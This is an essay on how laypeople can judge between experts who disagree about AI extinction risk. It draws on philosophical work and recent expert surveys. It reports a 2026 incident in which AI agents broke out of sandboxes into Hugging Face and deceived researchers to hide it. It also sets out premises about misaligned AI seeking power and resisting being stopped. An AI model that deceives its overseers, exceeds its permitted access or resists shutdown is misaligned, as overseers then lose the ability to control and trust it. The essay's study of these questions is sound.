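# How Laypeople Can Choose Between Experts Who Disagree About AI Risk

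## What the problem is, and how experts divide on AI risk

The novice/expert problem is the question of how someone who knows little about a field can justifiably trust one specialist over another when the two disagree. Philosophers have worried about it since Plato, and it comes up wherever people rely on doctors, engineers or economists. It has become pressing for artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the scientists who built the technology think it could end human life or human control of the future, while others of similar standing think this is fantasy. AI risk here means the chance that advanced AI kills most people or permanently disempowers humanity. Almost everyone who has to form a view of that chance, including legislators, is a layperson, meaning someone who cannot settle the question from their own knowledge of the field.

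Writers on this problem have given four main answers. Some say laypeople can choose between experts using external evidence about them. Others say laypeople should weigh the arguments directly, while a third group says they should distrust how convincing an argument feels. The most sceptical answer is that every test of an expert depends on trust the layperson already had.

Suppose a pharmacist reads BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) in mid-September 2026. In the interview, Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, calls the destruction of humanity one extreme that AI could lead to. Ten days later she comes across *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies the present boom. Hinton thinks an AI with a harmless task could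 develop its own subgoals, and that these could lead it to want people gone. On 1 October she reads in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

The three men shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning, so she cannot use the prize to choose between them. Her training lets her spot a dangerous combination of drugs, but it doesn't let her check whether a machine would form goals that nobody gave it, so she is a layperson on this subject.

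The principle that we should simply believe what people tell us has respectable philosophical support, but it doesn't help a layperson choose between Hinton and LeCun. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, the paper that sets out the novice/expert problem in its modern form, discusses two philosophers, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that a speaker's bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to accept it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. Burge adds the proviso "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". On this view, the pharmacist has some reason to accept Hinton's claim and equal reason to accept LeCun's, but she can see that the claims contradict each other, so she cannot be entitled to believe both.

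Staying with the expert she read first is no better. She read Bengio before LeCun because of when two newsrooms ran their interviews. If she had started reading in October, she would have read LeCun first, and she would have had the same evidence about which man knows more.

Splitting the difference between the two men wouldn't tell the pharmacist whether they deserve equal weight, because it assumes they do. The result also depends on how she combines their estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, lists Hinton's estimate of catastrophe at 10–20% and LeCun's at under 0.01%. If she uses 15% and 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 7.5%. Another standard method, multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, gives about 0.4%, roughly one-eighteenth as much. She would need a reason to prefer one method.

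Some fact about the speakers would help. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You can reasonably believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Learning something like this can also settle which of two rival experts to believe, but no similarly obvious fact discredits any of the three laureates.

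### What makes someone an expert

Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone who has many true beliefs about it and the skill to use them to reach true answers to new questions. Having fewer false beliefs than other people is not enough, because nearly everyone may be badly wrong about the subject. Goldman distinguishes this kind of expert from a reputational expert, whom people widely believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. The pharmacist mostly encounters reputations, which is the reason for the cautious term "putative expert". It means someone whom others present as an expert, whether or not that person really knows more.

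The word "expert" has a strong and a weak sense, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. Goldman distinguishes the primary questions of a field, which its researchers want answered, from secondary questions about what the evidence and arguments are and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in the strong sense has unusually extensive knowledge of both. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, for those who want it, in which thorough knowledge of the evidence and the competing views is enough. Suppose two people know every argument about AI risk equally well, but one is largely right about the danger and the other is largely wrong. Both are experts in the weak sense, but only the first is an expert in the strong sense.

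All three laureates are surely experts in the strong sense on how to train neural networks, since working systems have confirmed their ideas. But Hinton and LeCun cannot both be largely right about whether AI will end in catastrophe, so at most one of them is an expert in that sense on this question, and no working system yet shows which.

Plato raised this problem in his early dialogue the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a true doctor from an impostor. Testing someone's claim to be a doctor seems to take medical knowledge, which a layperson doesn't have.

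The philosopher John Hardwig set out the modern version of the problem in papers of 1985 and 1991, where he argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is blind. He thought people can still gain knowledge by trusting others, and in the later paper he at first wrote only that trust must be "at least partially blind". But he stressed that the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. She usually lacks some or all of the premises, cannot judge how strongly they support the conclusion, and has never heard most of the objections or the replies to them.

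Goldman grants this but denies that it makes trust blind. The pharmacist may lack Hinton's reasons for his conclusion but still have her own reasons to think that his are better than LeCun's, or the reverse. Similarly, jurors did not see the crime, but they can learn whether each eyewitness was at the scene and how well each one sees. Goldman examines five sources of evidence that might help laypeople judge experts in this way, from the experts' public arguments to their track records.

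### How far apart the experts are

Three famous men are a small sample, and the best recent picture of wider expert opinion comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts from industry, academia and policy as members. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute also ran a 2022 tournament on existential risk, which is the subject of its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

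The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the survey wave on catastrophe, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question concerned a serious but limited disaster, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

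The institute also asked forecasters how likely it is that, within five years, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive. Forecasters answered under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows.

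| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same expert's estimate of the risk from AI this century ranges from 2% to 10%, depending only on how fast the technology develops. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, including pandemics and nuclear war, at 15% by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

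The table is only an approximate measure of AI risk. It counts a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which falls well short of one that kills most people, and leaves out a future in which AI takes permanent control without mass death. The medians also don't show the highest and lowest estimates. The survey closed in June, before the security incidents and resignations that set off the public alarm of the autumn.

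Expecting harm from AI and expecting benefit from it go together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the preceding wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 42% of the public. Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI overall, but also much more likely to forecast a deadly accident. A layperson who sorts commentators into optimists and pessimists will misplace many of them.

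An older survey asked about AI risk almost exactly as defined above. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers given in the autumn of 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question. One version asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The 2023 results are still the usual point of comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, describes how the organisers of a public event at Harvard polled their audience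 and compared the results with the researchers' answers. The audience's mean was 50.5% before the event began, but people who choose to attend an event on extinction are not a random sample.

Individual estimates range even more widely. Besides Hinton and LeCun, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, Bengio at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%. Yampolskiy's estimate is about ten thousand times LeCun's. The list is second-hand, drawing partly on Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, and some people on it use "doom" to mean extinction while others mean loss of control.

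Even estimates attributed to the same expert can differ. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts Hinton's "independent personal assessment" at more than 50%, well above the 10–20% on the list. The two figures would be consistent if Hinton lowers the published one out of respect for colleagues who disagree, but readers will get quite different ideas of how alarmed he is depending on which figure they see.

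The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts that put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. LEAP's figure is 1% by 2030. Most of the difference probably comes from the MIT survey's lower threshold for what counts as catastrophic.

### What they disagree about

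Much of the dispute is over how to interpret events that both sides accept. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hinton stressed that the agents, whose task was to exploit a software flaw, had worked out how to cooperate and deceived the human researchers to hide what they did. Bengio sees this kind of autonomous action as the central threat. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments that should have contained them, and called such incidents "totally preventable".

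This division rests on a disagreement about goals. Hinton gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. So Hinton thinks more intelligence helps, provided the system's main concern is human well-being. He doesn't think this is true of today's systems, and Ma quotes him as saying, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." He also thinks a system much smarter than people would often take control from them simply because that gets things done. LeCun sees all this as an engineering problem. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) reported for a Korean news site that LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October, compared AI with aircraft and argued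 that, with proper safety standards, developing it is safer than building a jet.

The two camps also expect the technology to develop differently. LeCun said in Seoul that, outside mathematics and software, present AI only reproduces knowledge people have built up, and that a new kind of system will have to learn how the physical world works. He thinks a superhuman AI cannot appear suddenly and take over, because progress comes gradually and in many separate fields. Bengio's timeline is far shorter. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could threaten extinction within ten years.

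Experts also disagree about whether people would react in time. In their written reasons, LEAP's forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to force protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who expects this can agree with Hinton about AI itself and still give a low estimate of the risk.

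Some sceptics about extinction still worry about AI. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that AI already does harm and that many of its risks are real, but he rejects the claim that it will kill everyone by 2030. Someone could agree with him about 2030 and still fear that AI will kill everyone by 2060.

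### Why AI risk is a hard case

When two doctors disagree about a treatment, someone can eventually check whether patients got better. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so no expert has a record of predicting such events, and none has seen one, as the jurors' eyewitness had seen the event in question. Grace and colleagues concede that there are no established methods for making these judgments well, and their own results illustrate the difficulty. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer gave even odds by 2047. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same question, and the combined answer gave even odds by 2116. They could not explain the gap of some seventy years.

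It is also unclear which experts are best placed to judge AI risk. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting, or knowledge of the non-technical forces that will shape the outcome. A full assessment would draw on computer security, politics and economics as well as machine learning, which is presumably why LEAP's panel is so mixed. The choice of experts can affect the result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research are also the least concerned about catastrophe. This correlation could arise because reading the research makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read it.

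Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their supplement that roughly all the scientists of the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked global catastrophe, whereas the founders of modern AI split two to one over their own invention. Experts in a mature technical field do not disagree like this about how a machine works, they argue, so the AI field must be immature, and it is building powerful machines anyway. Their figure for the Manhattan Project is a guess, but the inference seems fair. It does not show which of the founders is right, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that it does.

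The last difficulty is time. Goldman assumes that some limit of time, cost or ability keeps novices from becoming experts before they have to make up their minds, and AI experts disagree about how soon that is. Hinton told reporters in September that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). LeCun sees no such deadline, and thinks executives do harm by terrifying the public with talk of AI killing everyone. The pharmacist doesn't have five years to decide whom to believe if Hinton is right, but she can take as long as she likes if LeCun is, so how long she allows herself already depends on which of them she trusts.

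## The view that indirect evidence can justify a choice

The pharmacist could escape this circle if she found evidence about Hinton and LeCun that didn't depend on first settling whether AI is dangerous. Goldman thinks such evidence exists. He writes R for an expert's reasons for believing a conclusion, and R* for the reasons a layperson may have, even without R, to think one expert's case is better than another's.

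Goldman contrasts the pharmacist's position with that of a scientist who has to decide how far to trust a colleague. The scientist can use a method that the philosopher Philip Kitcher called calibration. LeCun, for example, could compare Hinton's statements about neural networks with his own opinions and trust Hinton more the more often they agreed. He could also rely on other scientists whom he had already checked in this way. Either way, he starts from his own opinions about the field. The pharmacist can't use either method because she has no opinions about neural networks, or none that she would trust to settle a dispute between laureates.

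### What a layperson can check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the layperson cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, and she may be able to check it, either when the expert makes it or later. Esoteric statements can be easy to understand. For example, Hinton's claim that a system much smarter than people would often take control is in plain words, but the pharmacist has no way to assess it.

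The argument over the Hugging Face break-in includes both kinds of claim. OpenAI's agents got into the platform, which is an exoteric fact because she can read about it and both men accept it. The agents' instructions are exoteric too, if OpenAI publishes them. She most needs to know whether the agents' cooperation shows that AI systems are starting to act on goals of their own, and that question is esoteric.

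Goldman thinks a layperson can seldom get direct justification, which means being justified in believing an argument's premises and in thinking that they support its conclusion. Many of the experts' premises are esoteric. She will also struggle to judge how well they support the conclusion, because each expert will call his own evidence strong and his rival will deny it. In Hinton's example, an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide gets rid of people. The pharmacist knows that people produce the gas and can see that a world without them would produce less. But she would also need to know that a capable system would follow its instruction so literally and that its makers could not prevent this, and she can't establish either point herself.

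Goldman thinks a layperson can be indirectly justified in trusting one expert over another even if she can't tell whose arguments are sound. Suppose she watches Hinton and LeCun debate. Each time LeCun offers evidence, Hinton has an apparent rebuttal, but LeCun never manages to rebut Hinton. Goldman calls this kind of advantage dialectical superiority, and he thinks she may reasonably take it as an inconclusive sign that Hinton knows more. She first infers that greater expertise best explains how the debate went, and then that the man with greater expertise is more likely to be right. The same reasoning would favour LeCun if he had done better.

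Goldman distinguishes this from debating skill. Quick, smooth answers may suggest that a speaker has thought about the objections before, but he treats such answers as a much weaker sign, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

A debate is only one place to find indirect evidence. Goldman lists five sources, without claiming that the list is complete.

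1. The arguments experts give for their own views and against their rivals'. Someone who knows a subject well has usually met the main objections and worked out answers to them. How two experts handle each other's points is therefore some evidence of how much each one knows.
2. Agreement from other experts. A second expert who looked into the question for herself had a chance to catch the first one's mistake, so her agreement makes a mistake less likely. It adds nothing if she would have followed him whether he was right or wrong.
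3. Appraisals by meta-experts, who are people able to judge who is an expert in the field. Goldman includes degrees and other credentials here, because authorities in a field award them to people who have satisfied them that they know its methods and basic facts. A layperson can't test that knowledge, but she can find out that someone competent did.
4. Interests and biases. If two people contradict each other and only one of them has a reason to lie, common sense favours the other. Interests can distort sincere opinions too. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.
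5. Track records. An expert who has often answered hard questions in the field correctly probably has information or methods that will help with the next one.

American courts have long used other experts' opinions in this way. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for admitting scientific testimony was whether the principle behind it had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court then replaced this test with four criteria for judges to combine, including general acceptance and peer review.

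Goldman does not explain how a layperson should combine his sources of evidence. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, suggest that the simple intuition behind the list is that a layperson should believe the expert who does better on arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and track record, and who is unlikely to be biased. That is easy to follow when all the evidence favors the same expert, but it doesn't settle whom to believe when one expert has both the better track record and the larger financial stake.

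### Why track records should help most

Goldman says that track records may be the layperson's best source of evidence, but the pharmacist seems to need the knowledge she lacks to tell whether an expert was right in the past. She cannot check the expert's past answers if they were esoteric, and if they were exoteric, it is hard to see why getting them right would show any expertise.

Goldman's solution is that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to someone's position, which can change with time. He imagines a prediction, made in 2000, that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but on the day, anybody on the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, laypeople can infer that the person has some special way of knowing,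 without learning any astronomy themselves. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time 2025), which offers Goldman's sources to reporters as rules of thumb, makes the same point about weather forecasts. People can see whether it rained without understanding a meteorologist's models.

Repairs work the same way. A car owner may not know what is wrong with the engine, but she can see that it runs after the mechanic works on it. Goldman adds that many such questions have far more than two possible answers, so luck is a poor explanation of success. Someone who guesses at a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time. If only one of ten thousand medicines would cure a patient, a doctor who picked at random would have a one in ten thousand chance of finding it.

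Track records also matter because they can support the other sources of evidence. A layperson who counts how many experts agree must already know who the experts are. But if she has verified a few experts by their results, she can reasonably trust the people they trained and the colleagues they vouch for. Her trust in credentials and in expert agreement then rests partly on results that laypeople can check.

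Goldman admits that laypeople will only occasionally know the experts' track records. A juror, for instance, cannot investigate the witnesses. AI risk adds another difficulty. If an expert forecasts that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, laypeople cannot check the forecast until then, and if it comes true, nobody will be alive to check it.

### Why Anderson thinks democracy needs this ability

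Electorates face the pharmacist's problem when policy depends on technical research. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) starts from two demands that seem to conflict. Public policy should rest on good science and be democratically legitimate, but most citizens can't assess the science. If they also couldn't tell which scientists to trust, it would be hard to see how they could govern themselves responsibly on such matters.

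Anderson argues that most citizens cannot judge the research but have a second-order capacity to judge the people who report it, and whether the trustworthy ones agree. In her view, relying on other people's testimony does not make citizens unfit for democracy, because everyone relies on it all the time. But citizens must be able to tell whom to rely on and get the information they need to do so.

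She breaks trustworthiness into three judgments that citizens should make. The first is about expertise, which she ranks on an eight-step scale from laypersons to leaders in the field, with the weight of a person's testimony rising most steeply over the top three steps. The second is about honesty, which includes not misleading people by selectively reporting one's beliefs. The third is about epistemic responsibility, meaning whether a scientist answers the evidence and arguments that other researchers raise against him. These judgments may be harder than they look. *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and Nonexpert Credibility* (2024) argues that good intellectual practice often conflicts with what looks like good practice to a layperson.

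To show that laypeople have this capacity, Anderson tested it on climate change in April 2010. She used only sources that a person with a high-school education could find among the first few results of a simple Google search, or through prominent links from those results. Wikipedia led her to a survey in which 97% of the climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. It also led her to the Oregon Petition, which claimed 31,072 signatures against the consensus. Only about 1,400 of the signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* had contacted a random sample of 30 of these and found one active researcher.

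The political theorist Michael Fuerstein pointed out to Anderson that climate change is an easy case for her method. He said that a similar search on supply-side economics, the idea that tax cuts can pay for themselves, turns up confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus. Anderson replied that economists do have a consensus, and that knowledgeable citizens should make this clear to the public.

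That reply doesn't carry over to AI risk, where there is no consensus to publicise. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment in such cases, and the pharmacist would have to do so now. Her paper does not discuss what a legislator should do when a vote cannot wait for the scientists to agree. Suspending judgment also doesn't mean assuming there is no danger, so a legislator who cannot choose between Hinton and LeCun has no grounds for acting as if LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% were established.

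Anderson argues that citizens can judge experts well, but she worries that many don't. In a 2010 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans thought that claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated, up from 30% in 2006, although scientists had become more confident over the same period. She blames misleading media, the segregation of people by political opinion, and people's tendency to trust experts whose findings suit their values.

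### How much confidence indirect evidence can give

Goldman asks whether a layperson can justifiably give one expert greater credence than another, which is a lower standard than accepting one expert's view outright. He describes his paper as exploratory and his conclusion as mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". He says that reasons of the R* kind are not easy to get and that laypeople do not always have them. Anderson is more confident, but only where a consensus exists, and there she advises laypeople to accept it even if a few scientists dissent.

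The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times as probable the evidence is if a claim is true as it is if the claim is false, and it multiplies the odds of the claim. Suppose the pharmacist starts with even odds on whether Hinton or LeCun is the better guide to AI risk, then learns something that is twice as probable if the better guide is Hinton. Her odds become two to one in Hinton's favor, so she should be about 67% confident in him. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would make the odds four to one, or 80%, leaving a 20% chance that LeCun is the better guide.

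The estimate usually attributed to Hinton is only a 10–20% chance of catastrophe, so being 80% confident in him would not mean thinking a catastrophe 80% likely. If she takes 15% as his figure and 0.01% as LeCun's, and weights them four to one, her own estimate comes to about 12%, up from 7.5% with equal weights. Indirect evidence of this modest strength would move her estimate, but not very far.

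### Later defences and refinements

Goldman returned to the subject in *How Can You Spot the Experts?* (2021), which discusses the mistakes laypeople can make in identifying experts and how to avoid them. Others have revised or simplified the framework, and Thomas Grundmann, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, does both in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* He separates negative signs from positive ones. Evidence of fraud, bias or vested interests is a reason not to trust someone's judgment, but a lack of such evidence doesn't show that the person is an expert, because many honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject.

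Grundmann keeps few of the positive signs. He gives debating performance no substantial weight, since a quack may do as well as a real expert. He accepts track records where laypeople can check them, but he thinks these cases are limited. Many fields, such as history and philosophy, don't make the right sort of predictions, and scientists confirm many other predictions in laboratories, where laypeople can't follow the results. He thinks the best sign is agreement among experts, but relying on it is circular for someone who doesn't yet know who the experts are. To avoid this circularity, he proposes a minimal test. He says laypeople should treat members of the scientific community as experts, because science at its best selects for training, open competition and critical thinking, and then look for agreement among them. They should withdraw this trust if they learn that science is not working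 properly, as happened with Nazi race theory.

Grundmann's example is a 2019 German dispute over nitrogen oxides, pollutants from diesel engines. The lung specialist Dieter Köhler and 113 co-signers denied that slight breaches of the legal limit did any harm. On a television talk show, Köhler was quick-witted and had common sense on his side, while the epidemiologist who opposed him spoke awkwardly and cited study after study. Both were professors, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. But Grundmann points out that a quick look at Wikipedia would have shown that Köhler ran a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxides, and that the overwhelming majority of scientific experts agreed with his opponent.

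The test works well there because one of the two men was an outsider. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all belong to the scientific community, which is divided, so Grundmann's method would help the pharmacist dismiss a pundit but not choose among the laureates.

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) raises another problem. Expertise covers a whole field, but a person has authority on a particular question only if her belief about that question is well founded. The three laureates share expertise on neural networks, but that doesn't settle for the pharmacist which of them to believe about AI risk.

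Matthew Bennett, a philosopher at the University of Essex, distinguishes believing what an expert says from trusting what an expert recommends. This matters for AI policy because scientists often make factual claims and recommendations together. The pharmacist might accept Hinton's estimate of the risk and still reject a measure he supports, because she cares more than he does about the medicines that AI could help discover.

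Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo raise the more basic worry that Goldman assumes laypeople are competent and unbiased. They find close parallels between his list and the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account of how people ordinarily assess what others tell them. People already consider whether a source has been right before, how many others agree, and whether the source has an incentive to take care. This suggests that Goldman isn't asking for anything unnatural. But some people do these things badly, and those with strong political loyalties may misjudge a source because it belongs to the other side. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further. He accepts the criteria, but argues that laypeople can use them only to extend their existing trust to new sources, which helps only if that trust is well placed.

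Defenders of indirect evidence mostly agree that laypeople should not simply pick the expert whose claims sound more convincing. Grundmann notes that true scientific theories often strike laypeople as absurd, and that laypeople may not know what to think about specialised topics. He also argues that someone who recognises an expert as an authority should set aside her own reasons on the question, because the expert has already considered more evidence and reasons about it better. This argument applies only after she has worked out which expert to treat as the authority, which the pharmacist has not yet done.

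## The view that laypeople should weigh the arguments themselves

Other writers advise nearly the opposite of what Grundmann does. They think the pharmacist should spend less time comparing Hinton with LeCun and more time examining what each man says about machines. An expert's opinion is useful mainly because it usually rests on good reasons, so someone who can examine the reasons needs the opinion less.

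### Why a known argument makes status matter less

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that Arthur hears a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each assert something surprising about rocks. Arthur thinks the geologist is 90% likely to be right and the boy 10%. Arthur then hears two people make surprising claims about physics, one with a detailed argument and references, the other with an unconvincing argument. He again thinks the first is 90% likely to be right and the second 10%.

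The two pairs differ once Arthur learns more. If the geologist and the boy give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, Arthur has little or no reason to believe the geologist over the boy. But if he learns that the two people making claims about physics have the same credentials, he still has much more reason to believe the one with the better argument.

Yudkowsky explains the difference by cause and effect. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who come across them tend to believe the claim. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and Arthur learns little from it once he has the arguments. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and leaves the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at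 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90% whether or not it is night, so in probability terms the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

The pharmacist could reason like this in her own field. Suppose a cardiologist tells her that two drugs interact dangerously, and she starts with even odds. Suppose strong evidence exists for 80% of true claims of this sort and 10% of false ones, and the cardiologist endorses 90% of claims with strong evidence and 20% of the rest. He will then endorse 76% of true claims and 27% of false ones, so his endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 and raises her confidence to 74%. If she then reads the evidence and finds it strong, that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 8, which puts her confidence at 89%. His endorsement now adds nothing, because he endorses 90% of well-supported claims whether they are true or false.

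A layperson can weigh the arguments herself only if she understands the evidence. Otherwise, Yudkowsky says, technical arguments are "just impressive noises". He also admits that nobody can do without authority completely, because a leading expert is more likely to know of counterevidence and judging a step in an argument may take decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson commented that people seldom publish full technical cases, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but he thought people usually trust authority too much when they can partly judge the arguments. He made an exception for global warming because so many observations bear on it. He wrote that laypeople who check that evidence themselves will do even worse than those who try to pick the right authority.

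### Experts as advisers

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, defends a role for laypeople's own judgment even when they have heard only part of the case. Lackey argues against Linda Zagzebski, who follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that an authority's word should replace a listener's own reasons. Zagzebski thinks people should treat a recognised expert the way a driver treats a red light, stopping because the law requires it, without weighing how much of a hurry he is in.

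Zagzebski's main argument is that if an expert is wrong less often than you are, you will be wrong more often if you let your opinion overrule his. She cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials and are right only about 63% of the time.

Lackey replies that people could match the rats by treating the expert's word as very strong evidence while keeping their own reasons. They could even do better by making exceptions when they know the expert is wrong. Someone who has put her own reasons aside cannot do this. If her pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men, she has no reasons left to reject the claim as outrageous. She also cannot choose between two authorities who contradict each other, which is the choice the pharmacist faces.

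Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers, the way jurors weigh the testimony of specialists for the prosecution and the defence. An adviser has to be able to give reasons and answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results but tells him, on a colleague's word, that he has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is right, but she can't answer the patient's questions, so she should not assert it as an expert. By this standard, a laureate who offers only a percentage has not done an adviser's job.

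Lackey thinks this makes disagreement less damaging, because a layperson who cannot tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains the issues clearly and listens to objections. This would help the pharmacist decide whom to learn from, but a clear and patient adviser can still be wrong about AI. Lackey also considers complete novices, such as someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue and has no way to evaluate the answer. She says this person is still weighing evidence about the scientist's reliability. A complete novice would therefore still need Goldman's five sources.

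### How technical the case for AI risk is

The pharmacist should judge the arguments about AI herself if they are more like a claim about two drugs than like climate science. Many people who warn of AI risk think their case is simple. *The Basic Case For Doom* says that it has only a few steps and that "none of them are obviously wrong". *Deadly by Default*, a primer by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, is meant for "a smart high-schooler". Linchuan Zhang's *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026) is even shorter.

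The version below follows Zhang but adds a step about power. That step is central to Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), one of the fullest statements of the argument.

| Premise of the warning | Who can assess it now |
|---|---|
| The largest AI companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at almost all valuable work. | A layperson, because the companies' leaders say so in public. |
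| They will succeed, and many of the systems will pursue goals in the world. | Nobody yet. Agents exist, but none that outdoes people at almost everything. |
| The makers will be unable to ensure that the systems have the goals people intended. | Someone with technical knowledge, at least for present systems. |
| A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gain power and to keep people from stopping it. | A layperson, because power helps with almost any goal. |
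| Such systems would gain enough power to kill most people or take permanent control. | Nobody yet. |

Every premise is in plain words, but the reasons for believing one can be technical. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, describes how a system could learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it once people start using the system. The pharmacist can understand this, but she can't tell how often it happens.

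Longer versions of the warning are more technical. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* asks readers to imagine picking a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve a hugely ambitious technical goal, and argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Readers can't tell from everyday experience what such plans would contain.

Sceptics have no equally standard argument, but a reader can assemble one from LeCun's interviews, the hopes of some LEAP forecasters, and two collections of arguments. The research group AI Impacts pairs ten arguments for existential risk with counterarguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' statements about AI risk into chains of cause and effect. One of the speakers argues that whether a machine tries to preserve itself depends on its design.

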